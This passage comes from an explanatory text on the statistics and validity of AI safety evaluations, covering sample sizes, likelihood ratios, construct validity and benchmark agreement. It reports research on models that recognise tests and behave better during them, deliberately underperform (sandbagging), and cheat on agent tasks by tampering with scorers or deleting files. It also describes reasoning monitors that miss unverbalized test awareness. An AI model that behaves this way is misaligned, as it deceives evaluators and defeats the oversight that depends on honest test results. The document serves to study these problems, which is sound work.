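The engineer's script makes the same ten attempts regardless of what the agent in the sandbox knows. If the company instead gives the agent coding tasks and watches whether it ever tries to get out, the result depends on the agent's own choices. An agent with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that it is being tested, may behave better in the test than it would in use. A dead network can also produce a vacuous pass, but here the tested system itself makes one more likely.

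Let r be the probability that an unsafe model recognises the test, a the probability that it then behaves well for that reason, and d the probability that the test exposes it otherwise. The probability that an unsafe model passes is

ra + (1 − ra)(1 − d).

If safe models always pass a test and unsafe models that don't recognise it fail 90 per cent of the time (d = 0.9), a pass on a test that no model recognises has a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning it is 10 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If unsafe models recognise the test 80 per cent of the time and always change their behaviour to pass when they do, the ratio falls to 1.2. If they change their behaviour in only a quarter of those cases, the ratio is 3.6. The ratio therefore depends on both how often unsafe models recognise the test (r) and how often they act on that recognition (a), but r is much easier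 to study.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They scored each model by the probability that it gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

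These figures can't be used as r in the formula, because the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question while it works. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit, assuming the models answered honestly. Writing style also affected the scores. About 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed came from which model had written the replies.

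Testers more often check whether a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam did this in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which covered attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The comparison is more informative than a raw count because models sometimes suspect a test in ordinary use too. But the report warns that a model's not mentioning a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of one.

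Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal inside each of six openly available models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers showed one. The test prompts came from different collections than the ordinary ones, so the signal may partly reflect subject or style. Even so, a tester who discards only the runs in which a model mentions being tested may keep many in which it recognised the test. Anthropic chose the main case studies for a 2026 audit from runs without such remarks, and cautioned that this was far from enough.

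Deliberate underperformance, also called sandbagging, makes a pass weaker evidence when a low score counts as passing. When a developer tests a model to show that it can't help with a cyberattack, a capable model that answers badly on purpose will pass. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models could do this selectively when instructed to, scoring worse on dangerous subjects but about as well as before on general ones.

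*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that when researchers told models an evaluation was under way, the models distorted information less and took fewer risky actions, but also shifted slightly towards underperformance. Someone who measured only the first two would conclude that the announcement made models safer. The results don't show how often models change their behaviour when they suspect an evaluation without being told.

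*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that a provider may unintentionally run a model in a degraded state, which could also produce a low score. It advises evaluators to run a small trial first and compare the scores with published ones. This is a positive control for the test setup, but it wouldn't expose a model that underperformed only on dangerous subjects.

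### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would have done anyway, in which case a is zero and the test is no weaker as evidence. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it can vary partly independently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models, and another in which such changes altered how often models acted covertly.

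A model may suspect it is being tested just as often in real use, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). If an odd task makes a model suspect a test, and users set equally odd tasks, the model will be suspicious in both settings and the test can still be representative. This argument depends on how closely the test's tasks match users' tasks. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked, so making the scenario around an implausible task more realistic may achieve little.

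Comparing runs where a system recognises the test with runs where it doesn't is weak evidence of whether recognition matters, because the runs may differ in other ways. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a system with memory recognised tests more often than one without, and also scored higher on safety. Memory could have raised the safety score in some way other than by increasing recognition.

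Researchers can test the cause more directly by strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signal of test awareness and watching how it behaves. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. In scenarios that seemed real, Qwen3 normally carried out 20.1 per cent of harmful tasks, but 41.8 per cent when its awareness was suppressed, so ordinary tests would have understated its risk by about half. Suppression had the opposite effect on QwQ, reducing the figure from 36.2 to 28.8 per cent. Awareness can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, perhaps because some models comply more readily when they think a test has no real consequences. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a result similar to Qwen3's, in which suppressing signals linked to fake or suspicious content reduced Claude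 Sonnet 4.5's remarks about tests and increased its misaligned behaviour.

This kind of intervention can disturb other things in the model and may not remove the awareness completely. To check the method, researchers need another positive control, a model that they know behaves differently in tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add a harmless kind of annotation to its code during evaluations and leave it out in use. Changing the model's internal signals made it behave during a test as it did in use.

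In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models with a similar habit to examine the weaker method of removing remarks about tests from a model's written reasoning. After they removed every remark they could detect, one model still used the annotations 7.0 per cent more in test-like settings than in matched ordinary ones, and the gap for a smaller model was still 65.3 per cent. A monitor that only checked the reasoning for such remarks would have passed both models.

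## How much a run of passes can show

Even a test that detects every breach that occurs while it runs can miss a fault that rarely causes one, such as a leak that lets through one connection in twenty at random. The rarer the failure the company wants to rule out, the more attempts the engineer needs to make.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It then passes all n of them with probability

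(1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who has seen n passes can't calculate p from this, but can find the values of p that would have made a clean run unlikely. Setting the probability to 5 per cent and taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have passed all n trials less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 3/n an upper bound on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, and they call the shortcut the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

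If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the exact 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. For the sandbox, which refused all ten connections, the upper bound on the leak rate is 26 per cent. To rule out a leak rate of one connection in twenty with the same confidence, the engineer would need 59 independent attempts, all refused.

The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is over many uses, not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.57 per cent. That probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, sometimes heavily, as with the careless supplier whose sandboxes were nearly all open.

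The bound also assumes that the tester reports every run. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, it will pass a test of 520 prompts 59.4 per cent of the time. A team that runs the test twice will get at least one clean run 84 per cent of the time, and a report that mentions only that run will mislead its readers.

### Comparing two failure rates

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the likelihood ratio to measure how far a clean run should change a decision-maker's mind, which a bound doesn't measure. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may have an interest in how people judge such tests, but her main results follow from short formulas that anyone can recompute.

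She compares two hypotheses about a model. Under "elevated risk" it fails at some rate b, and under "acceptable risk" it fails at a lower rate g, which she usually sets at half of b. Kaur divides the probability of the result under elevated risk by its probability under acceptable risk, so in her paper evidence of safety is a number below 1. With acceptable risk on top, as in the sandbox calculations, a clean run of n trials has the likelihood ratio

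LR = ((1 − g) / (1 − b))ⁿ.

If b is 1 in 1,000, g is 1 in 2,000 and n is 520 (the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests), the ratio is 1.30, or 0.77 in Kaur's form. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should afterwards put the probability of acceptable risk at 56 per cent.

The ratio is so low partly because the two failure rates are close together. If a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is instead compared with a rate of zero (g = 0), the ratio rises to 1.68, which is still weak evidence.

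Turning the formula round gives the number of trials needed for a ratio of at least K:

n ≥ ln K / ln((1 − g) / (1 − b)) ≈ ln K / (b − g).

Dividing both failure rates by ten therefore multiplies the required number by about ten. The table gives Kaur's figures for g equal to half of b. Its last row uses a simpler standard, under which a model with failure rate b should pass the whole test less than 5 per cent of the time.

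| What a clean run should achieve | b = 1 in 100 | b = 1 in 1,000 | b = 1 in 10,000 | b = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds of acceptable risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Multiply the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiply the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Let a faulty model through less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

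AdvBench is large enough to meet three of the four standards when the failure rate is 1 in 100, but none when it is 1 in 1,000. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4 per cent chance of passing AdvBench, far above 5 per cent. It would still have a 12.2 per cent chance of passing the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts.

Which row to use depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as Rudner argued. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and thinks elevated and acceptable risk are equally likely before the test. The regulator should then require a ratio of at least 100. If the regulator initially thought elevated risk was only a tenth as likely as acceptable risk, a ratio of 10 would be enough.

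Kaur also calculates that if developers can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean run can't even double the odds that the control holds when b is below about 1 in 72,000. For such rare failures, she argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

This limit depends on the budget and on what the grader counts as a failure. The sandbox script could make 100,000 connection attempts at little cost, while having experts grade 100,000 conversations would be very expensive. A grader that flags an answer containing one step of a dangerous procedure will find more failures than one that flags only complete procedures, and the higher rate may be high enough for a test to detect. The tester then has to justify the link between partial answers and the harm that matters.

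Kaur finds that when b is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer, measured on a logarithmic scale. This seems to conflict with common sense, but both outcomes are evidence for a lower failure rate. A model with a rate of 1 in 100 would give about five harmful answers, and a model with half that rate would give two or three. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is 13.7 for no harmful answers and 6.8 for one. When b is 1 in 1,000, one harmful answer favours the higher rate and outweighs a clean run. This reasoning doesn't apply to the company's ban on outbound connections, because one successful connection breaks that rule whatever the average rate.

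Comparing two models takes more data than checking one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1 per cent of the time and one that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 22.6 per cent. If a developer reports that a new model gave fewer harmful answers than the old one on a test of that size, the difference may be due to luck.

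### Attacks that work on everything

The same formula applies to red-team campaigns, in which people or programs adapt their attacks to the model's replies. Here b is the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and g is the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A campaign's result is evidence about the model's safety only if b and g differ.

In Kaur's first example, a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model being acceptable is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to give the same ratio if unsafe models gave a bad answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models to 1 in 2,000.

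A second campaign also succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models, but it succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable ones, perhaps because its grader counts many harmless answers as harmful. If this campaign fails, the ratio is only 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. Five independent failures give a combined ratio of 7.6, which is less than the ratio from one failure of the better campaign. If it succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would be no evidence.

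Developers often report the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that work. Both campaigns would have a rate of 90 per cent against unsafe models, so testers can't tell from that rate alone which is the better safety test. To estimate b, they need a positive control, such as a model known to have the dangerous ability. Estimating g is harder because they need a model they already have good reason to consider acceptable.

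Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the formula, and real campaigns may be much worse at telling a control that holds from one that fails. Her argument is still a good reason for a developer with a limited budget to improve the attack or the grader before buying more prompts.

### What counts as one trial

All these calculations depend on n, the number of trials, which testers can easily overcount. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign. By Kaur's standard, a second independent trial starts from the beginning, with a different expert or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

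A safeguard's failure rate can depend heavily on whether it is calculated per attempt or per person. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports on public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one set of figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Only 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but 1,179 people, or 26 per cent, succeeded at least once. A company worried about a determined attacker would learn more from the second percentage.

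Even separate prompts may not be independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for such groups with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of prompts in a group, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 520 prompts are ten versions of each of 52 requests, and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample size is then 520/1.9, or about 274. Applying the rule of three to 274 trials gives a bound of 1.1 per cent, nearly twice the original 0.57 per cent.

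Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. Modelling the groups directly, with a separate failure rate for each, is more accurate. A standard model for this, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 0.8 per cent for the same 52 groups. If all ten versions of a request always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 52 trials, and the bound would be 5.6 per cent.

Her example from practice is Anthropic's 2023 model card (a developer's published description of a model) for Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. It found a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of the prompts, or 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic did not publish enough to calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. According to the model card, one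 of the four prompts caused trouble in about half of the responses to it, so the five responses to a prompt were not independent trials.

### Repeated runs and new scenarios

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

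With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, which is not a multiple of 0.8, so presumably some scenarios have several variants and there were more than 125 runs. However, the number of runs is less important than it seems.

An agent that cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score about 4 per cent. So would an agent that cheats at random in 4 per cent of runs, whatever the scenario. A company that knew which kind of task led the first agent to cheat could avoid giving it that kind, but the second agent might cheat on any task. For a customer to tell them apart, Gray Swan would need to publish results for each scenario, not just the average. Faisal reports that its free data is broken down by environment.

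Suppose an agent never cheated in 500 runs, 20 in each scenario. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.6 per cent if all 500 count as independent trials. That would be reasonable for cheating that happens at random, like the second agent's. For bounding the share of similar scenarios that reliably cause cheating, the tester has only 25 trials, one per scenario, and the bound is 11.3 per cent. If all scenarios in an environment give the same result, there are only 11 trials, one per environment, and the bound is 23.8 per cent. Another thousand runs of the same scenarios would lower only the 0.6 per cent bound.

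The published uncertainty is also large. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 per cent, far too high for chance to explain the difference. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent, and might well have scored the same as Claude on a different set of scenarios. Claude and Gemini 4 Neon were tested on the same scenarios, so comparing their results scenario by scenario could be more precise than comparing their averages.

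The sandbox has the same problem, because once the firewall's rules are fixed, a connection to a given address will usually succeed every time or fail every time. Ten attempts to reach one web server are therefore little better than one, though they might reveal an intermittent fault. Trying ten different routes would be a much better test.

### A fixed set of questions and questions in general

Whether a tester needs new scenarios or more runs depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, distinguishes two meanings of a model's accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider set of questions those might have come from.

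The two can have the same estimate and very different uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has K questions and the tester runs each one R times. Let B be the variance between questions, which is high if the model finds some much harder than others. Let W be the average variance within a question, which is high if the model's answers to the same question keep changing. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the variance of the average score is

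W / (KR) for benchmark accuracy, and B / K + W / (KR) for generalized accuracy.

More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. A model that always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other 20 wrong has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80 per cent, and running the benchmark again would add no information. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, because another hundred questions might contain more or fewer of the kind it can't answer. If a model instead has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, ten runs of each question leave both its accuracies uncertain by about 2.5 points either way.

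NIST researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the results, describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more from question to question. They were less consistent on repeated questions about whether a logical argument is valid, and their results varied less between those questions. An evaluator with money for more tests should therefore favour new questions for the table problems, and can get more out of repeated runs for the logic questions.

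Many evaluators average the scores and estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that the resulting intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they include variation from choosing questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. The intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions beyond the benchmark. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a reliable lead on a published test may not show that a model is better at such questions in general.

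The researchers recommend considering *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate each question's difficulty and each tested model's ability together. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it relies on more assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check against the data.

A script can test every item when a control covers only a fixed list, such as the ports on one outside server, so there is no sampling error. But if the control covers every server on the internet, the ports on one server are a small and unrepresentative sample, and any bound applies only to attempts like the ones tested.

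### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced the problem of rare failures long before AI developers did. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued against relying on tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

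In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate the failure rate airliners must meet. Regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. Together, those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no higher than about one per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

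Suppose a tester runs the system for n hours without a failure and knows nothing else about it. If every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability density of λ after the test is n × e^(−λn). The system gets through another n hours with probability e^(−λn), and averaging over λ gives

∫ n × e^(−λn) × e^(−λn) dλ = 1/2.

A clean record therefore gives only even odds that an equally long future run will also be clean. Getting those odds for a billion hours takes a billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 114,000 years, or 114 years with 1,000 copies running side by side. The rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

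Some AI requirements have the same difficulty. If a developer expects a model to hold a billion conversations and wants fewer than one catastrophic answer among them, sampling conversations before release can't show that the model meets that target. Kaur's limit of about 1 in 72,000 for 100,000 trials is nearly 14,000 times the target rate.

### Adding what engineers knew before the test

Airliners nevertheless have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that engineers have grounds for believing that the system has no critical faults before testing begins, because they have studied the design and the code and may have proofs about parts of it. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this belief with the test results, while assuming the worst about whatever the engineers don't know.

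Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that a system has no critical faults, but has no idea how often it would fail if it had one. The system then runs for n hours without failing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the assessor can expect another 10n hours without a critical failure.

A simple version of the calculation shows why. A faulty system that fails often would probably have failed during the test. One that fails extremely rarely will probably survive the next 10n hours too. The worst case lies between them, and is a faulty system with a 78 per cent chance of passing the test and a 91 per cent chance of failing in the 10n hours that follow. After a clean test, the probability that the system is faulty is

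(0.05 × 0.78) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 4.0 per cent.

The probability of a failure in the next 10n hours is 91 per cent of that, or 3.6 per cent. The assessor can therefore be at least 96.4 per cent sure of getting through those hours without a failure. When the assessor knew nothing, the figure was 50 per cent for only the next n hours.

Most of that confidence came from the assessor's initial belief. Without any test, the figure would already have been at least 95 per cent. An assessor who starts out only 50 per cent sure and sees the same n clean hours can guarantee only about a 60 per cent chance that the next 10n will be clean. A challenge to the conclusion should therefore focus on the grounds for the 95 per cent. A proof that the software meets its specification is a good start, but people still have to judge whether the specification is right.

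At first, the assessor needs confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months, not in the whole life of the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing, about 14 months for a single copy, might be adequate for that. If those aircraft then fly 100,000 hours without a critical failure, that record supports confidence in the next million hours, and so on up to a billion.

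This method suits the sandbox better than the agent inside it. An assessor can read the firewall's settings, list the devices through which data could leave and rely on proofs about the operating system. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly address conventional systems of this kind, and they require near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so before testing one, an assessor would struggle to justify being 95 per cent sure that it has no critical faults.

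For a clean record to build confidence, the system and the work it does must also stay much the same. An airliner's flight software changes slowly, but an AI developer may replace a model after a few months. The old model's clean record then supports confidence in the new one only as far as somebody can show that the differences don't matter.

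## Whether the test measures what the control is about

More trials reduce the uncertainty about a score, but they can't show that the score reflects the property the control is about, or that the system will behave the same way in real use. Premise 5 requires both. The sandbox script does fairly well on the first, because a successful connection is what the company's rule forbids. Many controls for AI systems are instead about properties that testers can't observe directly, such as safety, fairness or resistance to misuse, and have to infer from behaviour in the test.

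### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists have long had this difficulty with attributes such as anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such an attribute a *construct*, meaning something people are assumed to have that affects their test performance. To check a test of anxiety, researchers need a theory that connects anxiety with things they can observe. For example, scores should rise before an exam and fall after successful treatment. If they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl held that researchers validate an inference from a score, not the test itself, so one test can support some conclusions and not others.

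Samuel Messick extended this idea in *Validity* (1989). Textbooks had listed several separate kinds of validity, and Messick treated them as kinds of evidence for a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score. He also described two general faults. A test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something outside it, as when a mathematics exam's questions are so long that it partly tests reading.

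Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a simpler condition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between the attribute and the scores is not enough. For example, newer AI models may refuse more harmful requests, so a model's release date could predict its refusal rate. The date still doesn't measure refusal, because making a model more willing to refuse wouldn't change its release date.

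On Borsboom's account, a test is either valid or not, regardless of whether anyone has evidence for its validity, while for Messick validity comes in degrees and depends on how the test is used. An assessor can use Borsboom's condition to work out what would have to be true for the test to be valid, and Messick's account to judge how good the evidence for it is. Borsboom's condition also raises the question of whether some controls concern a single attribute. "Protected against misuse", for example, may name several separate ones.

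### A refusal test tagged to a misuse control

Suppose another control requires the company with the sandbox to protect its coding agent against misuse. An engineer writes 400 direct requests in English for harmful programs, and a language model judges each answer. The test passes if the agent refuses at least 98 per cent of the requests.

*Content evidence* concerns whether the test items represent the whole construct. People can misuse a coding agent by asking for malware outright, splitting the job into harmless-looking steps, posing as security researchers or hiding instructions in a file. The 400 requests cover only the first method. An expert can find this gap by comparing the requests with a list of known ways to misuse such agents, without running anything.

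*Convergent evidence* is agreement with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that work differently. If the engineer tested ten agents, the ones that refused the most requests should also be the ones human attackers found hardest to misuse. Agreement with a second list of direct requests would be weaker evidence, because both lists leave out the same attack methods.

*Discriminant evidence* shows that the score doesn't mainly reflect something other than what the control is about. For example, an agent that refused every request, even one to fix a spelling mistake, would score 100 per cent on a test of refusing harmful requests. The engineer can check for this by adding harmless requests on similar subjects, such as how antivirus software recognises a virus. An agent with good judgement should answer these and still refuse the harmful ones.

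Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the last two kinds of evidence in the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* (1959). Researchers measure several attributes, each by several methods, and correlate all the results. Measurements of the same attribute by two methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of two attributes by the same method. If they don't, the scores may reflect the method more than the attribute.

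### How benchmark papers justify their scores

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers deal with these questions when they publish language model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 experts chose 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

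| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, particularly in alignment benchmarks, where terms such as "harmlessness" have no agreed meaning. Most papers (61.2 per cent) treated their subject as a combination of several abilities.

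Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which include defining the construct, testing only that construct, sampling the tasks properly and analysing errors. They recommend measuring each part of a combined construct separately. They also illustrate how using a convenient source of questions can limit the conclusions a test supports. The AIME, a mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions would not predict how well it performs with larger numbers.

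The percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that two experts reviewed, their agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.52 out of 1). A benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues that it is, but a company that tags such a benchmark to a control has to make that argument itself.

### Looking for one tendency behind a refusal score

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested that argument in the case of refusal. It examined whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Four of the leaderboard's five datasets seemed relevant. On three of those four, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 per cent, and almost every model passed almost every item. Such datasets are *saturated*, meaning that they can't distinguish between the models now on the leaderboard,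 though they may still expose a weak model.

The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67 per cent. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items with *item response theory*, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simpler form,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models with different values of θ. If a single tendency drives the answers, one θ per model should predict which items that model passes, but if there are several tendencies, each model needs several values.

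The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted various versions of the formula to the rest and compared how well each predicted the hidden ones. The best version with one θ gave the hidden results an average probability of about 72 per cent (a geometric mean, converted from the paper's error measure). A version with three values of θ did better, at about 77 per cent. It used separate values for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

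Copyright stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with whether it judges a request dangerous. Without the copyright items, using two values instead of one improved the predictions only from about 75 to 76 per cent. The audit therefore gives a good reason to report copyright separately, but a weaker reason to separate the other two.

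In a second test, Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse. If nothing else affected the answers, these models should have passed each item equally often, but their pass rates differed on 13 items. When the researchers matched the models separately on each of the three types of request, only one of those differences remained. This fits the idea that the overall score mixes different behaviours, but the test included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and models from the same company are hardly independent.

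If a company sets one pass mark for a score that combines several kinds of misuse, a model can pass while failing completely on one kind. HarmBench has 56 items on chemical and biological harm. A model that answered all of these and refused everything else would score 86 per cent, well above the leaderboard's average. An assessor who wants protection against each kind of misuse needs a pass mark for each kind, whether or not the model's behaviour on all of them comes from one tendency.

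### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergent and discriminant evidence on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what they claim to measure, and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. They then excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended heavily on answer format.

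Scores on capability benchmarks, such as those for reasoning and knowledge, mostly correlated with each other, but often as strongly between benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated poorly, and for refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the correlations were frequently near zero or negative. A company could therefore score well on one refusal benchmark and badly on another, and either result could have the same label.

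The bias benchmark BBQ seems to measure reasoning ability rather than bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

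The scoring method also had a large effect. When Desai and colleagues used both the label and the answer format to predict how closely two benchmarks would agree, the format's coefficient was 0.275 and the label's was 0.138. When they distinguished benchmarks only by whether a language model judged the answers, sharing a label no longer predicted closer agreement.

The clearest success was the distinction between refusal and *over-refusal*, the rejection of harmless requests. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and predicting their answers required separate estimates of the two tendencies. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, fitted its own label much better than any of the capability labels the researchers tried. The engineer with 400 harmful requests could therefore add harmless ones to measure over-refusal, which the original test misses. The trade-off also suggests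 that a high refusal score partly reflects a general tendency to refuse.

Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is bad. Desai and colleagues compare safety with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, that need not rise and fall together. Two safety benchmarks may likewise disagree because they measure different parts of the same subject. That defence works only if the developer says which part each benchmark measures, and a tag for the whole subject doesn't show this.

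Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied particular harms on a smaller scale in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They tested 13 openly available models on five benchmarks whose categories all come from AI providers' usage policies, and applied Campbell and Fiske's comparison to ten categories. The figures in the first column should be higher than those in the second.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
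|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

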